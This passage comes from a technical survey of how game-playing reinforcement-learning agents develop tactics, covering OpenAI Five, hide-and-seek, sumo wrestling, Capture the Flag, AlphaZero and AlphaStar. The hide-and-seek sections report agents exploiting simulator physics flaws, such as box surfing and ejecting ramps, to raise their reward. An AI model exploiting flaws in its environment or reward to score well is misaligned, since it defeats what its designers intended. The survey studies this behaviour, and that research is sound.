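| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its carrier | +5 | Every hero on the team |
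| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | +0.2 | The hero that gains them |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Losing all health | −2 | The hero that loses it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |

The developers penalized kills because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward.

The system adjusted these rewards before using them. Suppose a hero kills an enemy 20 minutes into a game and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. If we ignore the health lost in the fight, the killer's reward before adjustment is 1.8 for the gold plus 0.8 for the experience minus 0.6 for the kill, or 2.0. The victim's is −1.

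The first adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The killer's team averaged 0.4 and the victim's team −0.2, so every hero on the killer's side gains 0.2 and every hero on the victim's side loses 0.4. The second adjustment mixes each hero's reward with its team's average. A setting called team spirit determines the share that comes from the average, and here it is 0.3. The third multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

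0.6^(minutes played / 10)

which is 0.36 after 20 minutes.

| | Killer | Each of the killer's teammates | Victim | Each of the victim's teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the event | +2.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| After subtracting the enemies' average | +2.20 | +0.20 | −1.40 | −0.40 |
| After sharing within the team | +1.72 | +0.32 | −1.16 | −0.46 |
| After the adjustment for time | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.42 | −0.17 |

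The subtraction makes the whole reward zero-sum, so a side gains from gold only by collecting more than the other. Without it, two copies of the agent could both do well by collecting gold peacefully at opposite ends of the map. The adjustment for time is needed because heroes become far more powerful as the game goes on. A hero that struggled to kill one creep at the start can later kill several with one stroke, so the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward and training would neglect the opening.

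Even after these adjustments, gold could matter as much as victory. At the start of a game, a lead of about 830 gold per hero earns as much reward as winning. After 40 minutes, the same reward takes a lead of about 6,400 gold. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, which leave the best strategy unchanged, but they acknowledge that this guarantee does not apply. It fails for the gold reward because a hero keeps the reward even after losing the gold, whereas a potential-based reward would be taken back.

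A smaller agent rewarded only for the final result also learned to beat a scripted program, though much more slowly. In the main run, the developers' ideas about good play influenced every stage of learning, so OpenAI Five did not learn its tactics from wins and losses alone.

### How the playing style changed

OpenAI described the first stages of learning in June 2018, shortly before the main run began. In the earliest games, heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, they spread out along the lanes, the three paths that connect the bases, and killed creeps for gold. After several days, they moved between lanes to help one another and tried to steal bonuses from the enemy's side. Later they learned to attack buildings as a group of five.

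Some of the agents' choices matched recent professional practice. They often gave up the lane that was easiest for them to defend in order to control the enemy's equivalent. The professional commentator William "Blitz" Lee said he learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it.

Early in the main run, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to building up resources. If it gained an early advantage, it could win in under 20 minutes. If the other team avoided these fights, OpenAI Five fell behind, had no way to recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later it directed more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still fought in large groups when it was well ahead, but avoided fights and gathered gold when it was behind.

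The lengths of its matches fit this account. The table covers the major matches that Berner and colleagues list for the main run:

| Period | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 3, lasting 17 to 25 minutes | 5, lasting 36 to 52 minutes |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12, lasting 17 to 49 minutes | None |

The agent won only short games in August, but in October it won two that lasted more than 48 minutes. There were few matches, the opposing teams differed, and in one of the August losses the audience had deliberately given the agent a poor set of heroes, so the game lengths support the description but don't prove it.

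The reason the style changed is less clear. Self-play may explain it, since reckless fights stop working once the opponent learns to avoid them. But during the same run, the developers raised the agent's discounting horizon from 60 seconds to 14 minutes, which alone would make gathering resources more attractive. Berner and colleagues also warn that the shaped reward probably influenced the style, and that their description of it relies on comments from human players.

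At the end of the run, OpenAI Five still played differently from people in several ways. It moved its heroes around the map much more than people do, who usually assign each hero to one area and move it only occasionally. People often retreat when a hero is low on health, but the agent seemed to judge precisely when an attack was still worth the risk. It also readily used up items and powerful, slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity. Discounting future rewards could have encouraged this habit, but the developers report no test of that idea.

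### Predicting the winner

In late June 2018, the developers added a network output that estimated the probability of winning. They trained it much like the value function, on the same 34-second pieces of play. For the last piece of a game, the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For any other piece, the target was the network's own estimate of the probability of winning at the end of that piece.

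Berner and colleagues replayed the first game against OG, the world champions, through successive versions of a second agent, Rerun, to see how the predictions developed. Version 5,000 still played poorly, but its predictions already partly reflected which situations led to a win. The predictions of later versions grew closer to those OpenAI Five had made during the match, although the two agents had learned from separate sets of games.

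OpenAI Five's estimate fell about five minutes into that game, when OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, the agent's heroes killed three of OG's, gathered in the middle lane and advanced, and the estimate rose to 95 percent. The agent won after 38 minutes.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained separate small networks to predict events from the agent's memory, without altering the agent. In tests on 1,000 self-play games, predictions of which enemy buildings the team would destroy were at their best by version 10,000 of the agent. Predictions of the team's own losses kept improving until version 56,000, the last one tested. In the first game against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they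 indicated an attack on a tower in OG's base, then stopped when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

These results show that the agent's memory contained information about what it would probably do next. Raiman and colleagues take them as evidence that it planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but an observer with no access to any plan could also judge from the ten heroes' positions where an attack is likely. A stronger test would be to change the relevant part of the memory and check whether the heroes attacked a different building.

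OpenAI also used the win predictor to choose heroes. Teams in Dota 2 take turns picking heroes before the match, but OpenAI Five had trained only with random line-ups. At the start of a game, matches differ mainly in which heroes are playing, so the first prediction is an estimate of how good the line-up is. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough to calculate a prediction for each. A separate program then picked the hero with the best predicted result, assuming the opponents made their strongest replies.

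OpenAI (2018) used an early version in three public games against a team of strong players, four of whom had been professionals:

| Who chose the agent's heroes | Predicted chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program | 95% | Won after 22 minutes |
| OpenAI's program | 76.2% | Won after 25 minutes |
| The audience, trying to make it lose | 2.9% | Lost after 36 minutes |

Human observers had thought the first match-up was about even. Three games are too few to show whether a prediction of 76 percent comes true 76 percent of the time. The predictions also assume that the agent plays both sides, and people may use the same heroes differently. The predictor gave a low value to Earthshaker, which people rate more highly, because the agent had trouble aiming one of the hero's abilities. The predictor's values therefore reflected the agent's skills as well as the strength of the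 heroes.

### When results mislead

Roshan is a powerful monster that belongs to neither team and stays in one part of the map. Killing it yields the Aegis, which earned every hero on the team as much reward as winning the game. Early in training, the agents had no chance against Roshan and learned never to approach it. This made sense while their heroes were weak, but they kept avoiding Roshan after they became strong enough to kill it. Policy gradient theory predicts this kind of persistence when the alternative action has become rare.

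To solve this, the developers set Roshan's health at random in each training game, between zero and the normal amount. Some of the agents' rare attacks then succeeded and earned a large reward. The network's inputs included Roshan's maximum health, so the network could learn to attack a weak Roshan without immediately taking on a strong one. In July 2018, OpenAI announced that the agent could deal with Roshan, and credited new features and randomisation. This explanation seems convincing, but the developers do not report an ablation that separates the effect of the random health from that of the other changes.

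They did run an ablation for another problem. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who approached. This earned more reward in the short term, but the team missed the gold in the other two lanes. The developers then randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes and penalized it 0.15 per second for leaving them. That comes to 9 per minute, before any adjustment for time, or nearly twice the reward for a win. Yet when they later trained an agent without lane assignments, it did about as well. The penalty may have helped the earlier version, but the final system apparently did not need it.

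Learning to use new actions posed a problem similar to learning to attack Roshan. When the developers gave the network control of something that a script had handled, its first attempts were usually clumsy, and it sometimes quickly learned never to use the action. It then could not find the few situations where the action was useful, or learn the skills that depended on it.

Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. When control of buyback moved from a script to the network, the network at first used it worse than the script had. Because the same network controlled both allies and enemies, the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. The developers then introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from zero to 100 percent. If the agent's rating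 fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

In Rerun, the agents' reward and rating both fell as they began to use an item called Divine Rapier. The item is very powerful, but it falls to the ground when its carrier dies, and an enemy can pick it up. When the developers repeated the experiment without the Rapier, the rating kept rising, so the item was probably the cause. How it caused the decline is less certain. Berner and colleagues suggest that the Rapier changed hands so suddenly that rewards became too variable for the agent to learn a reliable value function. The original run had avoided the problem, perhaps because the Rapier was introduced only after the heroes were sharing all their rewards equally.

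The clearest evidence that the agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward came by accident. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member took 128 learned weights left over from an abandoned experiment and replaced them with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward was about the same. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward, so it was unlikely to find this improvement. Random changes to the same weights always made the agent worse, and the developers could not explain why setting them to zero helped.

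Mistakes in the reward can also go unnoticed when an agent plays well. OpenAI found a bug in an early version that had beaten amateur teams: it heavily penalized reaching level 25, which every player would normally want to do. The same version had no input for shrapnel, a zone of falling projectiles that people can see on the screen. The agent learned to walk out of the zone because it could observe its health falling, but it did not learn to avoid walking in.

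### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG by two games to none, in 38 and 21 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG opened with unusual heroes and tactics to exploit the agent's supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play.

OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG is weak evidence of how often it would have beaten them, because a given side would win 2–0 one time in four if the teams were equally strong. The agent's 12 consecutive wins against four professional teams, including OG, are much stronger evidence that it played at professional level. If every game had been an even contest, the chance of such a run would have been about 1 in 4,000. But all four teams had to play a restricted version of Dota 2 that the agent had practised far more than they had. OpenAI also let the public play against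 the agent for four days, which tested it against a much wider range of players.

The result shows that self-play with a detailed reward can produce championship-level play in this restricted game without imitating human matches. It doesn't show which parts of the system were necessary. During the run, the developers doubled the size of the network's memory, changed the learning rate, how far ahead the agent valued rewards and how much teammates shared them, and tried other settings they later reversed. OpenAI attributes the improvement since its defeats in August 2018 mainly to eight times more training compute, but the agent's inputs, its actions and the game also changed over those months. The champion agent won 99.9 percent of games against the August agent, partly because they played on a version of the game that only the champion had trained on.

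### Rerun

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final network design and game version. They changed only four settings during training. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the original run's compute. It won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and was still improving when they stopped.

This is good evidence that the original agent's strength did not depend on a lucky start or on its complicated history. Rerun also never played against OpenAI Five during training, so it did not win by practising against that opponent. Four smaller runs with identical settings also suggest that a lucky start was not necessary. Their TrueSkill ratings differed by only about 2 points during early training, while a gap of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80 percent win rate for the stronger agent.

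Rerun was still only a partial replication. The same team used the same code, reward list and scripted rules, and planned the four changes using what it had learned from the first run. The experiment therefore does not show whether another reward would have worked, or how well another group would have done without those lessons. Berner and colleagues compare the two agents' strength and predictions but not their tactics, so it is also unclear whether Rerun went through the same early phase of reckless fighting.

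The comparison also revealed a drawback of continuing one run for ten months. OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, despite using about five times as much compute. Habits from earlier versions of the game or the repeated changes to its network may have limited it. Berner and colleagues leave it to future research to find a way to continue a long run without this drawback.

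## Studies that track strategies as they appear during training

Most accounts of how tactics changed in StarCraft II and Dota 2 depend on what developers and professional players happened to notice. In some smaller games, researchers have measured behaviour at many points in training, for example by counting the boxes that agents move or recording which openings they prefer. These measurements show more reliably which tactic came first, though they seldom show why.

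### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and walls in random places. An agent can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that only the agent's team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

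After the preparation phase, the hiders receive +1 on each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 on each step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 if they stray too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, but the reward isn't sparse, because they get feedback on 144 of the 240 steps. The discount factor is 0.998, so a reward 100 steps after a hider moves a box counts for 82 percent as much as an immediate one.

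New behaviour appeared in six stages. Baker and colleagues give the number of games for each of the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number for the sixth.

| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| Shelters | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
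| Ramps | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride to the shelter on top of a box |
| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock the unused boxes before building |

The order fits the idea that each side's progress gives the other something new to learn. Seekers have little use for a ramp until hiders build a shelter, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them. The researchers also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked, and both changed along with the stages. A more direct test would be to stop training the seekers before they learn to use ramps and check whether the hiders still learn to lock them.

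Reward alone would have been a poor guide to these changes. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

### The physics of box surfing

In the simulator, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent isn't touching the ground. Grabbing a box ties the agent to it, so an agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves carries the box along underneath. A person couldn't do this, because their feet would push back on the box as hard as they pulled. The boxes are too high to climb, but agents could still climb the locked ramps at the edge of the arena. Seekers dragged a box next to a ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box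 and rode it to the shelter.

The agents also found other faults, several of which the technology site Packt Hub lists from OpenAI's account of the project. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the simulation of contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle. The learning algorithm reinforces these tricks as it does the intended tactics, because both raise the reward.

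In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered food around the arena and rewarded hiders for keeping it from the seekers. The hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and box them in, a strategy that didn't depend on faulty physics. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

### What the six stages depended on

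With the standard settings, the agents reached ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours of training. Each update used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games needed, but runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached ramp defence. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the policy gradient, which may explain the difference. The value function also needed information about the whole arena during training. When it received only the agent's own observations, the agents never got past using ramps with the same amount of computation.

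The full sequence of six stages depended on the arena as well as on competition. With random walls, all six appeared even when one hider faced one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without the walls, the same one-against-one game produced only two stages, and the hiders used boxes as movable shields. Larger teams without walls reached four stages. Perhaps a wall makes a first shelter easier to discover by chance, because it already provides one side.

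### Tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five tasks without opponents to find out what they could reuse from their earlier training. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents that had earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for agents trained at hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
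| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained networks, but slower learning |

Although the later agents had built shelters in millions of games, they did only about as well on the two building tasks as agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use boxes. Agents did get better at returning to their starting point, by 20 percent between the first stage and the last, so some memory for places seems to have carried over. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are too entangled to reuse separately. OpenAI adds that the agents had little practice on the new tasks. Watching an agent build a shelter in one game was a poor way to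 predict whether it could learn to build one elsewhere.

### Wrestling and goal-shooting

Hide-and-seek agents can move from the start, but a simulated human body with 17 powered joints falls over. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained human-like and four-legged bodies at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and two games about getting past an opponent. A win generally earned +1,000 and a loss −1,000. Random movements almost never win such a contest, so the researchers added an exploration reward for basics such as staying upright and moving towards the goal, and phased it out:

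reward on each step = α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × result

The result was zero until the final step. The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0, usually over the first 10 to 15 percent of training. After that, the agents learned only from the result, except that a successful goalkeeper earned up to 1,000 extra for touching the ball and staying on its feet.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the exploration reward throughout. In sumo, these agents learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, but they lost clearly to agents whose exploration reward had ended. This was partly because a human-like wrestler earned 5 per step for staying upright, so 200 steps on its feet were worth as much as a win. In the penalty game, kickers that kept the reward carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a properly trained goalkeeper easily stopped them.

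The agents developed tactics in response to their opponents. In one game, a blocker learned to raise an arm to stop a runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. Four-legged agents used their legs to topple opponents. In one sumo run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Goalkeepers learned to move in response to the kicker, and kickers learned to move quickly left and right near the ball, which Bansal and colleagues describe as fooling the goalkeeper. Like a bluff in poker, such a feint can help only if the opponent reacts to it. A researcher could test whether the movement works as a feint by making the goalkeeper ignore the kicker's movements and seeing whether the kicker's advantage disappears.

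The choice of training opponents also affected strength here. Human-like wrestlers won 25 percent of their games against agents trained in other ways when they had trained only against the latest opponent, and 63 percent when they had trained against opponents from the most recent half of the run. Four-legged wrestlers did best when they trained against opponents from the whole run, perhaps because even an untrained four-legged body is hard to push over, while an untrained human-like one falls by itself.

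Transfer results were more encouraging in a test with simulated wind than in hide-and-seek. Without further training, a sumo agent stayed upright for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. But sumo mostly requires resisting pushes, so the new task was similar to the old one.

Robots in more recent work still need such preparation. In *HARL-A* (2025), a set of simulated contests for robots, a four-legged robot learns to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, and only then faces an opponent.

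### Capture the Flag

Bansal and colleagues chose the exploration rewards themselves and decided when to end them. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues let a population of agents adjust such rewards according to results. The agents played Capture the Flag in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it home, and tagging an opponent sends that player back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only their own screens, and the map changed every game.

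Thirty agents trained together, usually with teammates and opponents of similar skill. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own set of weights that turned these events into rewards. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to earn more of these rewards. Meanwhile, the system replaced agents that won less often with slightly altered copies of agents that won more and of their reward weights. If a larger reward for tagging led to more wins, for example, it would tend to spread through the population. A simpler agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

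The agents' rewards and tactics both changed over the course of 450,000 training games. Early agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag and often waited in the enemy base for it to reappear, a tactic known as base camping. Midway through training, agents frequently followed their teammates, but they later mostly stopped, much as AlphaStar's agents discarded their early rushes. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, by which time the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures had both doubled. The larger penalty may have encouraged defence, but the attackers were also improving, and the two effects can't be separated by timing alone.

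Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for tactics they had not defined in advance. They used an algorithm to sort short stretches of play into 32 groups by similarity, then counted how often each group occurred. They also tested what information they could recover from the agent's internal state. Facts about the agent's own base appeared first, then facts about the enemy base and picking up the flag, and only later facts about its teammate's situation. The trained agents' tactics also worked against human players. After 12 hours of practice, two professional games testers won only a quarter of their games against a pair of agents, although the agents' faster reactions and more accurate tagging account for part of that advantage.

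### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so a human idea such as king safety could appear in its network only if training produced it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many such ideas using a method called probing. They fed positions from human games into copies of the network saved at different points in training, and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each concept, they then fitted a simple formula:

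estimated concept score = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that are mostly zero, and b is a constant. The true scores came from the chess program Stockfish and from 116 other definitions the researchers wrote. If the formula works on new positions, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to read.

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. After about 16,000 steps, material (the total worth of each side's pieces) began to predict its evaluation of a chess position. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became useful predictors from about 32,000 steps. Standard openings emerged between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

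Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied samples of games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that the main improvement after 32,000 was in understanding attacks on the king. He also thought AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this idea with games from sharp and quiet openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, a difference too small to be much evidence of which it learned first.

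Separate AlphaZero runs could also end with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs came to favour the Berlin defence about 90 percent of the time, and the other two favoured a pawn move almost as strongly. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so small random differences early in training may decide which one an agent adopts. AlphaZero's choice of first move also developed differently from that of human players. Early recorded players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares and later generations tried more alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down.

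Probing can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may even detect something that is only correlated with the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) therefore also tested how AlphaZero played Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero's performance on these tests improved about halfway through training. By the end, it could use all the helpful concepts to win, but in a quarter of the tests for wasted moves it still made moves that could not affect the result.

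### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for ideas that people lack, which a probe for human concepts can't find. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, so that the ideas would come from late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the chosen line scored higher at every step.

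They then filtered the candidate ideas with two tests. An idea had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of the network improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The idea also had to be easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues report these scores:

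| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king's position, then retreated it to that square. It used this familiar idea to prepare a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and two of four new ones afterwards.

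The sample was small, with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player gained only one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier positions. The players' comments are separate evidence of novelty, since the players called some of the ideas new or unnatural even though they could follow them once they saw the solutions.

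### What counts as unexpected

Researchers call behaviour "unexpected" when it is new to a game's designers, is new to its human players, or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Box surfing surprised the designers and also relied on unrealistic physics. Trapping the seekers also surprised the designers, but it was a sound plan under the rules. Base camping in Capture the Flag was already well known to human players. AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans can't depend on faulty physics, because the rules of chess are exact.

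These distinctions affect how strong a surprise is as evidence. Chess grandmasters are harder to surprise than a game's designers, because people have studied chess for centuries, while the designers may have thought about their game for only a few months. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages of hide-and-seek did not surprise OpenAI's team, who suspected that the agents had then finished developing. A trick that depends on a flaw in a simulator shows how thoroughly training can search that simulator, but it is useless wherever the flaw is absent. Expectations also change with experience. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, asked of hide-and-seek, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?"

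Selective reporting makes such surprises harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues present their agents' tactics mainly through video highlights. They note that different runs often led to somewhat different behaviour, but they don't count how many runs produced a feint or a sidestep, so the highlights show only that training can produce these tactics, not that it usually does. In Capture the Flag, the algorithm found 32 groups of behaviour, but the main chart of progress follows only three. Schut and colleagues deliberately selected ideas that were new and teachable, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unfamiliar to people.

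Reporting failures and repeated runs reduces this problem. Baker and colleagues describe arenas where the later stages never appeared, and a version of the game in which hiders ignored food that would have earned them extra reward. McGrath and colleagues publish results for both the concepts their probes could detect and those they could not.

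## Controlled comparisons: rewards, opponents, human data and teamwork

To find out why a tactic appeared, researchers can train versions of an agent that differ in one factor, such as the reward or the choice of opponents. If behavior varies more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version, that factor is probably responsible. Because training takes a lot of computation, most such comparisons use short runs or simplified games.

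### Opponents in AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues ran AlphaStar's ablations on one map, with Protoss on both sides, and stopped each run after 10 billion steps. An agent in the full league took a little over two days to complete that many steps, and the full league ran for 44 days. They rated the resulting agents against 57 test opponents: 17 agents that followed particular human strategies, and 40 early players from the full league, half of them league exploiters. On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" and "Elite" programs are rated 418 and 603.

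The first comparison added exploiters to a league of main agents:

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 |

By the paper's rating formula, a 284-point lead means winning about two games in three. This lead is better evidence that exploiters strengthen the main agents than anything in the 44-day run, which had no league without exploiters for comparison. But the exploiters were extra learning agents, so the larger leagues probably used more computing power. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters, and main agents from the largest league had practised against players of that kind.

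The second comparison used only main agents and changed how they chose their opponents:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current agent, half past players chosen by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current agent only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past players chosen by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Past players with equal chances (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |

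The last column measures forgetting as the agent's win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, averaged over training. Plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the mixed scheme, a negligible difference. But it typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its own past versions, which the ratings alone don't show.

The table also suggests that the half of the mixture played against the current agent made learning fast, while the half played against past players preserved old skills. Fictitious self-play learned slowest, which fits the concern that it wastes games on opponents the agent already beats. Its theoretical guarantee concerns the average of many strategies over a long time, so a two-day test of the newest agent is weak evidence of how well the method would eventually perform.

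To study the learning rule separately, Vinyals and colleagues trained single agents against ten fixed opponents. With a standard update rule, the agent won 49 percent of its games. A different way of training the value function raised this to 73 percent, and the upgoing policy update, which keeps later mistakes from counting against earlier good moves, raised it to 82 percent. Giving the value function the opponent's observations during training had the largest effect. The agent won 82 percent of its games with this information and 22 percent without it. The policy never received the information, so the whole gain came from better estimates of which actions had helped.

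Another ablation varied the limit on the agents' actions per minute. Lowering the limit reduced their ratings significantly, but raising it also made them worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training on refining the control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

### How much came from human games

AlphaStar used human games in several ways, and the researchers added them one at a time:

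| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following openings from human games | 1,540 |

The agent with no human data did better than a program that never acts, but much worse than the "Very Easy" program. When the agent started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Penalizing it for departing from human play added another 380. One explanation is that the penalty, applied throughout training, stops the agent from abandoning copied skills, such as the use of air units, before it has mastered them. Each row of the table builds on the one before, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty or the openings would achieve alone.

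Other systems have reached a high level without human games, but they had advantages that AlphaStar's ablation lacked. AlphaGo Zero's search produced a better target for every move, and every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both players move at random. OpenAI Five received rewards for gold and damage throughout each match and trained for months. The Generals.io agent of Straka and Schmid is the closest counterexample. It faced hidden information and learned without imitation or shaped rewards, but its game has far fewer possible actions.

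The agent learned little about StarCraft II from wins and losses alone, reaching a rating of only 149 after 10 billion steps. It might have learned much more with a longer run, a better exploration method or a shaped reward. The ablation is strong evidence that AlphaStar, as DeepMind built it, depended on human examples.

### Win or loss alone in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues tested whether OpenAI Five needed its long list of rewards. They trained a small version that received a reward only for winning or losing, and compared it with one that had the usual shaped reward. The win-or-loss agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, far above a hand-written program that could defeat beginners (about 100) and far below the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions (254). It needed much more practice than the agent with the shaped reward to reach the same level.

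The experiment changed both the reward and the discounting horizon, so it can't separate their effects. The horizon was 180 seconds for the agent with shaped rewards and an hour for the win-or-loss agent. The longer horizon made the win-or-loss reward usable, because a win after 45 minutes had about 47 percent of its full weight at the start of the game, instead of almost none.

From watching the games, the researchers thought the win-or-loss agent played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. Credit assignment theory predicts this pattern, but the researchers report no measurements of either skill.

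The experiment with longer horizons trained copies of an already skilled agent. One copy kept the original 180-second horizon, so extra training alone can't explain the higher win rates. Together, the two experiments suggest that the algorithm can learn from distant results but needs much less practice when rewards are frequent.

Other small runs tested the entropy bonus, the extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. The standard setting worked best. A larger bonus made play too random, and removing the bonus slowed early learning but did not prevent it.

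The age of the data mattered more than Berner and colleagues expected. The policy gradient assumes that the training games were played by the current policy. When they delayed the data by about eight versions of the agent, a few minutes in a run of many months, training slowed significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and when each piece was used about six times, the agent seemed to stop improving at a very low skill level. Adding fresh data had diminishing returns. With eight times as much per update, the agent still needed about two fifths as many updates to reach a rating of 175.

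All these runs covered roughly the first week of training and used updates one eighth the size of Rerun's. Most settings had only one run. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so the large effects are probably real. However, a setting that helps an agent early in training may not help once it is an expert.

### Racing drones, alone and against a rival

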